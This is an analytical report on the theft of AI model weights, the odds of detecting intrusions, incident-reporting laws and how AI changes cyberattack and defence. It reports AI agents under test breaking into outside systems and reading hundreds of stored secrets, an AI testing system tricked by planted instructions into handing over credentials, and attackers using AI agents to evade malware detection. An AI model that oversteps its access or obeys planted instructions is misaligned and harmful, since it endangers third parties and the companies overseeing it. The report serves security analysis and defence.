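A distiller still gets less than a thief who has the weights. It needs its own model and the chips to train it, it copies the original only in part, and it has to start again when a better model comes out. It also needs access to the original, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Restricting access to a model therefore protects it fairly well against distillation, but doesn't make its weights any less attractive to a thief.

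### The incidents compared

Outsiders helped uncover at least half of these cases. Tips exposed the contractors' use of Mythos Preview and, apparently, the theft from Google. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents in its own systems, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Most of the culprits made little effort to stay hidden, so a careful spy could well have gone unnoticed for longer.

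Anthropic appears most often in the table, but its security isn't necessarily the worst. It has published more about its own failures than its competitors have. Zvi, who had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August edition, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A developer that searched less for failures, or disclosed fewer of them, would have a cleaner record. The cases here are only some of those that have become public.

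| Incident | What was reached | How long it lasted | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Designs of AI chips and the software that runs them | Almost a year of uploads, found 19 months after the first | Google, apparently after a tip | March 2024 |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Staff discussions of new technology | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; executives told staff in April 2023 | July 2024, from the press |
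| Anthropic's filters off for contractors | Models without biological-weapons filters | Eleven months, to April 2026 | Anthropic | August 2026 |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | An unreleased model without those filters | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| OpenAI's models under test | Hugging Face's servers and code; OpenAI's own stored secrets | About two days at Hugging Face; 54 days from first internet access to OpenAI's decisive alert | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
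| Anthropic's models under test | Outside organisations' systems and data | Hours per run; the earliest case unnoticed for about seven months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July 2026 for three cases, later for the fourth |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Systems on the live internet | Not disclosed | The institute | August 2026 |
| Distillation linked to Alibaba | Claude's answers and reasoning, in 151 million exchanges | At least May to July 2026 | Anthropic | By September 2026 |

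## Break-ins that nobody has noticed or reported

The public learns of a theft only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. A theft can go undetected, as the loss of the CIA's hacking tools did for a year, or be detected but undisclosed, as the breach of OpenAI's internal forum was for more than a year. Outsiders therefore hear about only some thefts, and have to judge how reassuring it is that they haven't heard of more.

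### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A year later, no such theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public. But their statement no longer quite holds for the AI industry as a whole, because of two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers.

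On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day. It first said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November it corrected this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. By then intruders had also reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them.

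*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators linked the first break-in to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, and a customer's unfinished model is worth far less than a leading model's weights. But the case shows that a company can notice a break-in without knowing what the intruder reached. Fireworks had hired a specialist firm to investigate, but it still took 34 days after discovering the intrusion to announce that models had been affected. If a frontier developer announces a few days after a break-in that its weights are safe, it may also have to correct itself.

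### What silence is worth

Suppose that *q* is the chance, before anyone considers the alarms, that someone has stolen a company's model. Let *d* be the chance that the company notices if this has happened, and assume for now that it never has a false alarm. If no alarm goes off, the chance that someone has stolen the model is:

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

The top line is the chance of a theft that nobody noticed. The bottom line adds the chance that no theft took place, so it covers every way the alarms could stay silent.

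If *q* is 20% and *d* is 50%, 20 out of 100 companies lose a model and ten of those notice. The other 90 have detected no theft, but ten of them, or 11%, have lost a model. Outsiders know less than the companies do. If victims publish half of the thefts they notice, the public hears of only five. That leaves 95 companies with an apparently clean record, and 15 of them, or 16%, have lost a model.

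| Chance that the victim notices | Chance of theft if the company has heard no alarm | Chance of theft if the public has heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 12% |
| 50% | 11% | 16% |
| 10% | 18% | 19% |

All of these figures start from 20%, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence in every row. Secrecy makes the most difference at the companies with the best detection. A company that would notice 90% of thefts can be fairly confident that no one else has its model, but outsiders can't share that confidence unless they also know the company would have told them about a theft.

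Equivalently, the absence of any report multiplies the odds that a theft occurred by 1 − *d*. People who start from different estimates will therefore still disagree afterward. If *d* is 50%, someone who began at 20% ends at 11%, and someone who began at 60% ends at 43%.

A single value of *d* is also misleading, because some attackers are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that the 20% consists of a 15% chance of theft by criminals, whom the company would notice four times out of five, and a 5% chance of theft by a state, which it would notice one time in five. If no alarm goes off, the chance that criminals have the model falls from 15% to about 3%, but the chance that a state has it falls only from 5% to 4.6%. The lack of an alarm is therefore fairly good evidence against theft by the attackers that companies are already best at stopping, but almost no evidence against theft by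 the attackers that worry people most.

Real alarms also go off for harmless reasons. If a security team gets 200 alerts a day and one a year comes from a spy, only one alert in 73,000 matters, and tired staff may dismiss it with the rest. In the calculation, *d* therefore has to be the chance that an alarm goes off and somebody acts on it properly. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but let the test continue.

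### What a clean record can rule out

Years without a known theft limit how common thefts can be. If five developers each go three years without one, that makes 15 company-years with no known theft. If each company has a probability *p* of a theft each year, and a theft becomes known with probability *s*, the probability of no known theft in 15 company-years is (1 − *ps*)^15.

The usual statistical test is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a one-in-twenty chance of occurring, and to rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. If every theft becomes known, this limit is about 18% a year. If half do, it is 36%. If only a fifth do, perhaps because victims notice 40% of thefts and make half of those public, the limit is about 90%, so a clean record rules out almost no values of *p*.

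These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the record hardly helps to choose between the rates that people argue about. If every theft came to light, the chance of 15 company-years with no known theft would be 86% at a yearly theft rate of 1%, and 46% at a rate of 5%. If only a fifth came to light, the chances would be 97% and 86%, which are so close that a clean record gives little reason to prefer the lower rate.

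Waiting for more data is impractical. To bring the limit down to 5% a year, five companies would have to go nearly 12 years without a known theft if every theft became known, and about 60 years if only a fifth did. The early years of the record may also be a poor guide to the later ones, since a model from 2023 was worth much less to a foreign government than one from 2026. The calculation also treats the companies as independent. If they share suppliers, 15 company-years contain less information than 15 independent ones would.

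### How often victims notice

Nobody can count undiscovered intrusions, so the evidence on *d* is indirect. Much of the best evidence comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies call in after break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median dwell time, which is the time from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

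The time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Spies and these workers both want to stay, whereas a ransomware gang eventually has to announce itself to get paid. The figure for IT workers is directly relevant to AI companies, because Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for jobs there in the same way.

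The victim noticed first in 52% of the cases. An outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Spies don't send ransom notes, so a company worried about spies should leave out the cases in which the attackers told the victim. Outsiders were first in about 40% of the rest. The victims might have found some of these intrusions later, but it would be rash for a company to assume that its own alarms will catch nearly everything.

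If a company has a 5% chance of noticing a thief on any given day, a thief who needs 18.5 days to copy a model has a 39% chance of finishing undetected. The median dwell time for espionage, 122 days, corresponds to a daily chance of only about 0.6%, which would give the same thief a 90% chance. A frontier developer that monitors traffic leaving its weight servers should do better than this, because most spies in Mandiant's cases weren't sending terabytes over a slow, closely monitored link. Still, a company that relies on a slow link to protect its weights needs evidence that it would notice the copying.

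Some intrusions last much longer than the median. A group with suspected links to China has used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM against American law firms, technology companies and suppliers of online software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, as estimated, a thief who stayed hidden that long could have used a stolen model for the entire time it was ahead of open models before the victim knew.

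The group stayed undetected for so long partly because it chose machines that nobody was monitoring. It put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, which usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. In at least two cases it copied virtual machines that held passwords or login systems and took files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. In several cases it logged in with genuine credentials and downloaded whole code repositories. If an AI company's training code were stolen this way, the theft would look like an engineer's normal activity.

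Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, has stayed even longer in American critical infrastructure. US agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years, according to the joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Volt Typhoon also relies on valid accounts, and it studies its targets closely before and after it breaks in.

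All of these figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. If Mandiant's clients had suffered twice as many espionage intrusions as it investigated, and the other half were still undiscovered, the published median would still be 122 days. The clients are also an unusual group, because companies that deal with a break-in themselves, or never learn of it, don't hire Mandiant. Average dwell time can also rise because detection has improved, since a company that starts searching old systems will find intruders who have been there a long time.

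Frontier developers probably notice more break-ins than the typical client does, since they spend heavily on monitoring and know what a thief would want. That may justify setting *d* near 90% for criminals. For a patient state, a value above 50% is hard to defend without direct tests, given the long intrusions, and the true value could be much lower.

### Whether a stolen model would give itself away

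Someone more optimistic could reply that a thief has to use a model to benefit from it. A criminal would try to sell it or demand a ransom. If a rival company offered it to customers, its behavior and odd mistakes would match the original's. Running it for many users takes thousands of chips and a large staff, any of whom might talk. On this view, someone would have noticed a theft by now, even if the victim's alarms had failed.

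This argument is good when the thieves are criminals or careless rivals. If victims notice half of these thefts, and the thieves' later behaviour exposes 80% of the rest, only 10% stay secret. If we again start from a 20% chance of theft, hearing of none would lower it to about 2%.

This argument is much weaker for states, because a thief who runs the weights independently escapes the developer's monitoring, as Nevo noted in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. An intelligence service could use a stolen model to search for software flaws or read intercepted messages, on its own computers and with staff whose jobs already require secrecy. It would also have a strong reason to hide the theft, because a developer that found out would close the way in, and the service could lose its chance to steal the next model. Britain kept secret for almost 30 years after the Second World War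 that it had read Germany's Enigma messages. If quiet use exposes only 5% of the thefts that the victim misses, the chance that a theft has happened stays at about 11% even when none has come to light.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, also makes the theft of weights harder to detect. A company that stole Claude's weights and used them to improve its own model would leave much the same evidence as one that trained its model on Claude's answers. Several Chinese companies have been doing the latter on a huge scale, so it is the obvious explanation when a foreign model answers suspiciously like Claude. A hidden mark in the weights might distinguish the two, but only if investigators could get hold of the thief's copy.

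Foreign intelligence services might still learn of the theft by spying on the thief. They could warn the victim privately, as governments sometimes do after intrusions, but they would often keep the theft from the public to protect their sources. A company that has received no warning from its government therefore has slightly better evidence that nothing was stolen than a member of the public who has seen no report of a theft.

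### Finding what the alarms miss

A company can raise its chance of noticing a theft, and a few of the methods for doing so also produce evidence it could show outsiders.

Decoys are probably the cheapest option. A company creates a file, login or server that no honest employee has reason to use, such as a folder that appears to hold the next model's weights but holds random numbers. Anyone who uses it sets off an alarm. RAND calls for decoys from SL3 upwards. If decoys caught 30% of the thieves whom the other alarms missed, they would raise *d* from 50% to 65%, and the chance that a theft had happened despite the silence would fall from 11% to 8%. Decoys produce few false alarms, although a backup program or an AI agent exploring the files may set one off. They do little against an insider who knows where the real weights are.

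Attack exercises are the only direct way to measure *d*. Mandiant advises companies to have a team imitate the latest methods of real intruders, and to time how long the defenders take to notice and respond. If the team makes 20 separate attempts and the defenders notice 15, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 51% to 91%. Even if they notice all 20, it could be as low as 86%. The result also holds only for attackers like the team, and hired testers rarely wait in a network for a year and can't threaten an engineer's family.

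Outsiders seldom see the results of attack exercises. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments, which proposed that the law require regular exercises covering weights, algorithmic secrets, training systems and insiders. Developers would tell a government agency which categories of problem the exercises had found and how far they had fixed them. If the agency also received the number of attempts and the number that defenders noticed, it could estimate *d* for each company.

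Another approach is to assume that an intruder is already inside and search for them. The advisory on Volt Typhoon urges operators of critical infrastructure to do this, and Yoder and colleagues explain how to do it for BRICKSTORM. A company first lists every appliance it owns, including machines that somebody was supposed to switch off years ago. It then looks for behaviour that makes no sense, such as a firewall logging in to an employee's desktop computer, or a copy of a password server made at night and deleted half an hour later. Searching for known malicious files or web addresses is less reliable, because the group behind BRICKSTORM did not reuse either from one victim to the next.

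Outside specialists have an advantage in such searches because they have seen what the same group did elsewhere, but the company has to give them wide access to its most sensitive systems. A single search can also miss a well-prepared intruder. In one case the group installed a new backdoor after the victim began investigating and set it to stay inactive until a date months later, so a company that declared itself clean after searching for a few weeks would have been wrong.

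Companies can also search for past intrusions if they have kept their records. Many keep logs for 90 days, so if an intrusion lasts 393 days, they have no record of the first ten months, including the day the intruder got in. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the group had already removed its backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. Intruders also delete logs, so Mandiant recommends sending copies to a central store at once and treating any unexpected gap as an alarm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that the appliances have so little storage that investigators often find few traces to confirm that an intruder was there.

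Without logs, a company that finds an old intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder took the weights. It has to guess, and it has a strong commercial reason to assume that they are safe. Keeping several years of detailed records is expensive, but it costs little compared with training a frontier model. AI has also made such records far easier to read, as Anthropic showed when it searched hundreds of millions of them for signs that its models had reached outside systems.

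That search also shows why outsiders find it hard to judge a company's detection. Casar had asked Anthropic whether it collected network logs from its test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that the company had not answered, and objected that outsiders could not check its assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. Companies have good reasons not to publish raw logs, which may contain customers' secrets or help the next attacker. An independent reviewer could instead examine them in private and publish a conclusion, which is roughly what Anthropic has asked METR to do for the test incidents.

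### Duties to report

Better detection doesn't help the public if a company that finds a break-in doesn't report it. To address this, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring developers to report serious incidents, and Anthropic has proposed such rules for the whole United States.

| Rule | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
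| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | If it results in death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's emergency office; law enforcement or another public safety body in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | A state office |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | If it is a serious security breach, even if nobody is hurt | Five days after the company becomes aware | The EU AI Office |
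| Anthropic's proposal | Whenever someone copies the weights without permission | 15 days from discovery, or from facts that make it reasonable to believe it has happened | A federal agency |

The condition in the first row excludes many thefts. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the theft of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state that quietly used the stolen weights, or a rival that used them to build a better product, would probably never trigger the duty to report. The law has other triggers, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time any of these applied, it would mostly be too late to warn people.

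The European code is stricter. It covers serious breaches even if they have not yet hurt anyone, and its five-day deadline leaves little time to work out what an intruder took. Fireworks would have had to file a first report long before it knew that the break-in had affected models. The code allows for this because it calls for an early report followed by updates. It is voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories.

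These reports go to governments, and the public may see little of them. California exempts them from public records requests, and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what a company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). Anthropic's proposal includes a similar exemption. Confidentiality is reasonable, because a company will say more about how an intruder got in if the next intruder can't read it. But under this kind of duty, only the government learns what the company knows. In the example with *d* at 50%, a regulator that received every report could lower its estimate from 16% to 11%, while everyone else would stay at 16%.

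The public can also learn of break-ins from employees. The press reported the breach at OpenAI more than a year after staff learned of it. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high and that it is unclear what will happen after a report. An engineer who knows of a hidden theft would have to judge whether it could lead to harm on that scale before relying on this protection.

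No reporting duty covers a theft that the company hasn't noticed. Such a duty can discourage a company from looking, because the deadline starts when it discovers a theft, and a company that never searches its old logs will have less to report. Anthropic's wording would reduce this problem a little, since the deadline would also start when a company had facts that made it reasonable to believe a theft had occurred. A rule requiring companies to search regularly for thefts and keep logs for a minimum period would help more.

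Starting on 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the first summary lists no thefts of weights, models may still have been stolen, because the absence will mean only that no developer reported a theft that it had noticed and that had killed or injured someone.

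## How AI changes attack and defence

RAND's five classes rank attackers by the people, time and money they can put into an operation. If an AI model can do some of the work, a small group can run operations that used to need a large one. A company that met a given security level in 2024 and has not changed its defences since may therefore no longer be safe from the attackers that level was meant to stop.

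The usual claim is that AI reduces the skill, time and money an attack requires, so that criminals and amateurs gain abilities once limited to states. The effect could be large even if AI helps only a few of these groups. Suppose 1,000 groups can run at most an OC2 operation against an AI company and 20 can run an OC3 operation. If AI lifts 5% of the weaker groups to OC3, the company faces 70 groups at that level instead of 20. States would gain mainly by attacking more often. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

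AI helps more with some of the attack routes on RAND's list than with others. It can search code for flaws and write convincing emails to staff, but it is much less useful for bribing an engineer or taking over a building.

### What attackers have done with Claude

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker, but in this sample it barely distinguished the least skilled users from the most skilled.

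About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which someone stealing a model would usually have to do. But attackers increasingly used AI after breaking in, and the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

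These figures show that beginners now attempt many of the same things as experts, but not how often they succeed. Anthropic included only accounts it had enough detail about, so the sample may not be typical. It also had no comparison group of similar people working without AI, and some of the measured rise in risk could come from better detection.

The cases in Anthropic's September report on misuse provide more evidence about results. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude look for flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches, aimed at network appliances, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. RAND's experts had estimated that one capable person with a few weeks had only a 20 to 40% chance of making progress with a zero-day. The spies behind BRICKSTORM also hid in network appliances, for more than a year on average.

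In other cases, the attackers worked quickly. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that reads its alerts each morning could easily miss the whole attack. A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic linked to the group that broke into Microsoft's email, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it.

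A Russian-speaking criminal gang that had previously targeted hotel booking sites attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, but Anthropic's defences stopped every attempt.

Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse, and as a company that sells AI, it has some interest in its models looking powerful. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen logins, which good routine security makes much less useful. None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Either the safeguards on those models worked or Anthropic missed the misuse, but the attackers did all this with weaker models.

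### What Claude Mythos can do

The best public evidence on the stronger models is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two Claude models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete attack by morning.

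Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. By comparison, RAND assumes a budget of $10,000 for an OC2 operation and $1 million for an OC3 operation.

However, the OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. AI companies have more reason to worry about flaws in the software that separates cloud customers sharing a machine, since an intruder could use one to reach another customer's data. Mythos Preview found such a flaw but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

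The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a step up from earlier models, in an evaluation that OODA Loop republished. Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days, though the testers had told it to attack and given it network access. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects to Anthropic asking for trust without giving details.

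Schneier is right that other models find many flaws. The publicly available Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws by February, according to *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The Firefox experiment suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantage is in turning flaws into attacks. If the rest of Schneier's argument is also right, restricting access to Mythos would withhold less from attackers, which is bad for defenders.

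Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* explains that NSA staff used Mythos against the agency's own networks in an internal test. Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist spread the remark, later said it shouldn't be read literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out those caveats.

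International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim or named the systems. The testers may have started with access or knowledge that a foreign spy would lack, and Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models at the time. His account is therefore weak evidence that an outsider with Mythos could enter an isolated network, but somewhat better evidence that such networks have flaws an intruder already inside could exploit quickly.

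Abilities like these also make a model's weights more attractive to steal. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model to attack the company that built it.

### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new method for signing data, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December do affect cryptography in use. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

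Official statements have differed on how serious the threat is. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A separate NSA notice the same day called them a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if, for example, the attacks are still too expensive for most people, but outsiders can't check whether they are.

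Independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised companies to switch quickly to new methods (Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). After a private briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These two methods protect most web traffic and online banking (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

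The companies that made these discoveries now have another secret to guard. A mathematical weakness is as hard to protect as an algorithmic insight, because it may fit on a few pages. An intelligence service might value such a weakness more than a model, because the service could use it to secretly read other people's messages.

The secret will lose much of its value once everyone has moved to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the American standards for it do not have the same weaknesses. But the rest of the internet may take years to switch, and messages that someone has already recorded will stay exposed. Others may also find the weaknesses before then. Every laboratory with a strong model learned from the announcement that there was something to find, although few organisations would have hurried to switch without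 a warning.

AI companies also rely on cryptography for their own protection. Hardware security keys, software updates and the attestation reports used in confidential computing all depend on digital signatures. Many of these signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, and if an attacker could forge them, several controls could fail at once.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027 and expect to finish critical systems earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to replace an algorithm quickly as the real measure of readiness, because the next discovery could affect the new methods as well.

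### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Defenders can use the same models. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

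Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Most of the serious flaws it found there were still far from fixed:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
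| Reported to the people who maintain the software, including 175 that nobody had checked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

So the model was usually right, but people could not keep up with its findings. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The count was also early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the figures were not much better five months into the project, when the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger. Only 9.8% of findings of all severities had reached a maintainer, and 0.8% had been fixed.

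Companies that fix their own code are much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is encouraging for frontier developers, but they also run a lot of code that they must wait for others to fix. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

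A published fix can also increase the danger to people who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time before everyone has installed a fix the "patch gap".

Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and a company takes 14 days to install each fix. The company is safe from these attacks. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 13 days per fix. With 20 serious fixes a year, that is 260 days of exposure if the periods don't overlap. Finding flaws faster leads to more fixes, which increases the exposure of a company that still takes 14 days to install each one.

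### Proofs and automated investigation

Developers can make some software safe from a whole class of flaws, so they don't have to find them one at a time. One way is to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a memory error. A computer can check such a proof step by step, so if an AI model writes it, nobody has to trust the model.

A proof about code holds no matter how clever the attacker is, which makes it particularly useful against attackers whose models keep improving. But it covers only the property proved. Software proved free of memory errors can still have a badly designed login page, and no proof about code can stop an employee from giving away a password.

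AI can also investigate suspicious activity. If a model flagged 90% of real intrusions and 1% of harmless alerts, a security team that gets 200 alerts a day would have only about two to examine, and any alert caused by a spy would have a 90% chance of being among them. A model can respond within minutes, which matters if an attack takes only three hours.

There is much less public evidence that AI can detect intrusions by reading records than that it can find flaws. Anthropic's search of its old test records showed that AI can handle the volume of records. At a bank that took part in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But neither case shows how many intrusions AI would miss, and a spy who expects AI to read the records could plant text in them to mislead it.

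### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a login and permission to change a company's code is in practice an insider, like an employee, whether or not it has anything like a motive. The gang that wanted an unreleased Claude model hid instructions in material that one AI vendor's automated testing system processed. The system gave the gang its stored credentials, including keys to several companies' models, without the gang having to bribe or threaten anyone.

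Companies have long limited what staff can do, and much of that experience applies to agents. Each agent should have its own account, access only to what its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task ends. OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets during the July incident, surely far more than their tests required.

Other safeguards for employees work less well for agents. A company can't deter an agent with the threat of prison. Each employee may have a small chance of betraying the company, largely independent of the others, but a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies. Requiring a second approval for access to weights therefore adds little security if both approvals come from copies of the same model, so at least one should come from a person.

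Accountability depends on records of which agent took an action, for which task, and which employee started it. If agents work under employees' own logins, an investigator can't tell an agent's actions from an employee's. Stolen keys also hide who acted. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the activity appeared to come from the key's owner. Anthropic advises companies to guard AI keys and agents' connections as carefully as the credentials for their main systems.

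Each agent also needs a named employee who is responsible for its permissions and can switch it off. An agent that has to wait for permission gets less done, so a company in a close race may be tempted to give its agents wide access and fix any problems later.

### Which side gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the long run, although attackers may have the advantage at first. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now use them routinely to protect important software. Developers can search their code for flaws and fix them before they release it.

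The comparison has limits, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, whereas an AI agent can go on to break in, steal logins and copy files. Defenders also have to fix nearly everything. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, the defenders fix 80, and an attacker finds ten of the 100 at random. The attacker has a 90% chance of finding at least one that hasn't been fixed. Even if the defenders fix 99, the attacker still has a 10% chance.

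Defenders have much better odds if both sides find the same flaws. If attackers use similar models, the flaws they find first may largely be ones that defenders found and fixed months earlier. How much this helps defenders depends on how much the two sides' findings overlap, how long defenders have the best models to themselves, and whether they install the fixes in that time.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others called this period the "defenders' window" in a public letter, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The window may be short. By September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious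 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Such limits extend the window only until someone steals an equally capable model or releases one without them.

In June, intelligence agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems could be months away, not years (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but nobody had seen a proportionate rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts for crime, since ransom demands are hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about espionage, which victims often take months to notice.

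Researchers could get better evidence by giving some teams of beginners an AI model and others none, then having all of them attack copies of the same network. Investigators of real attacks could record how many of the flaws used had already been found by defenders' models, and how many victims had not installed an available fix. If most successful attacks used flaws that already had fixes, companies would need to install fixes faster. Even a company that installed every fix immediately would have reason to worry if most successful attacks used flaws that no defender's model had found.

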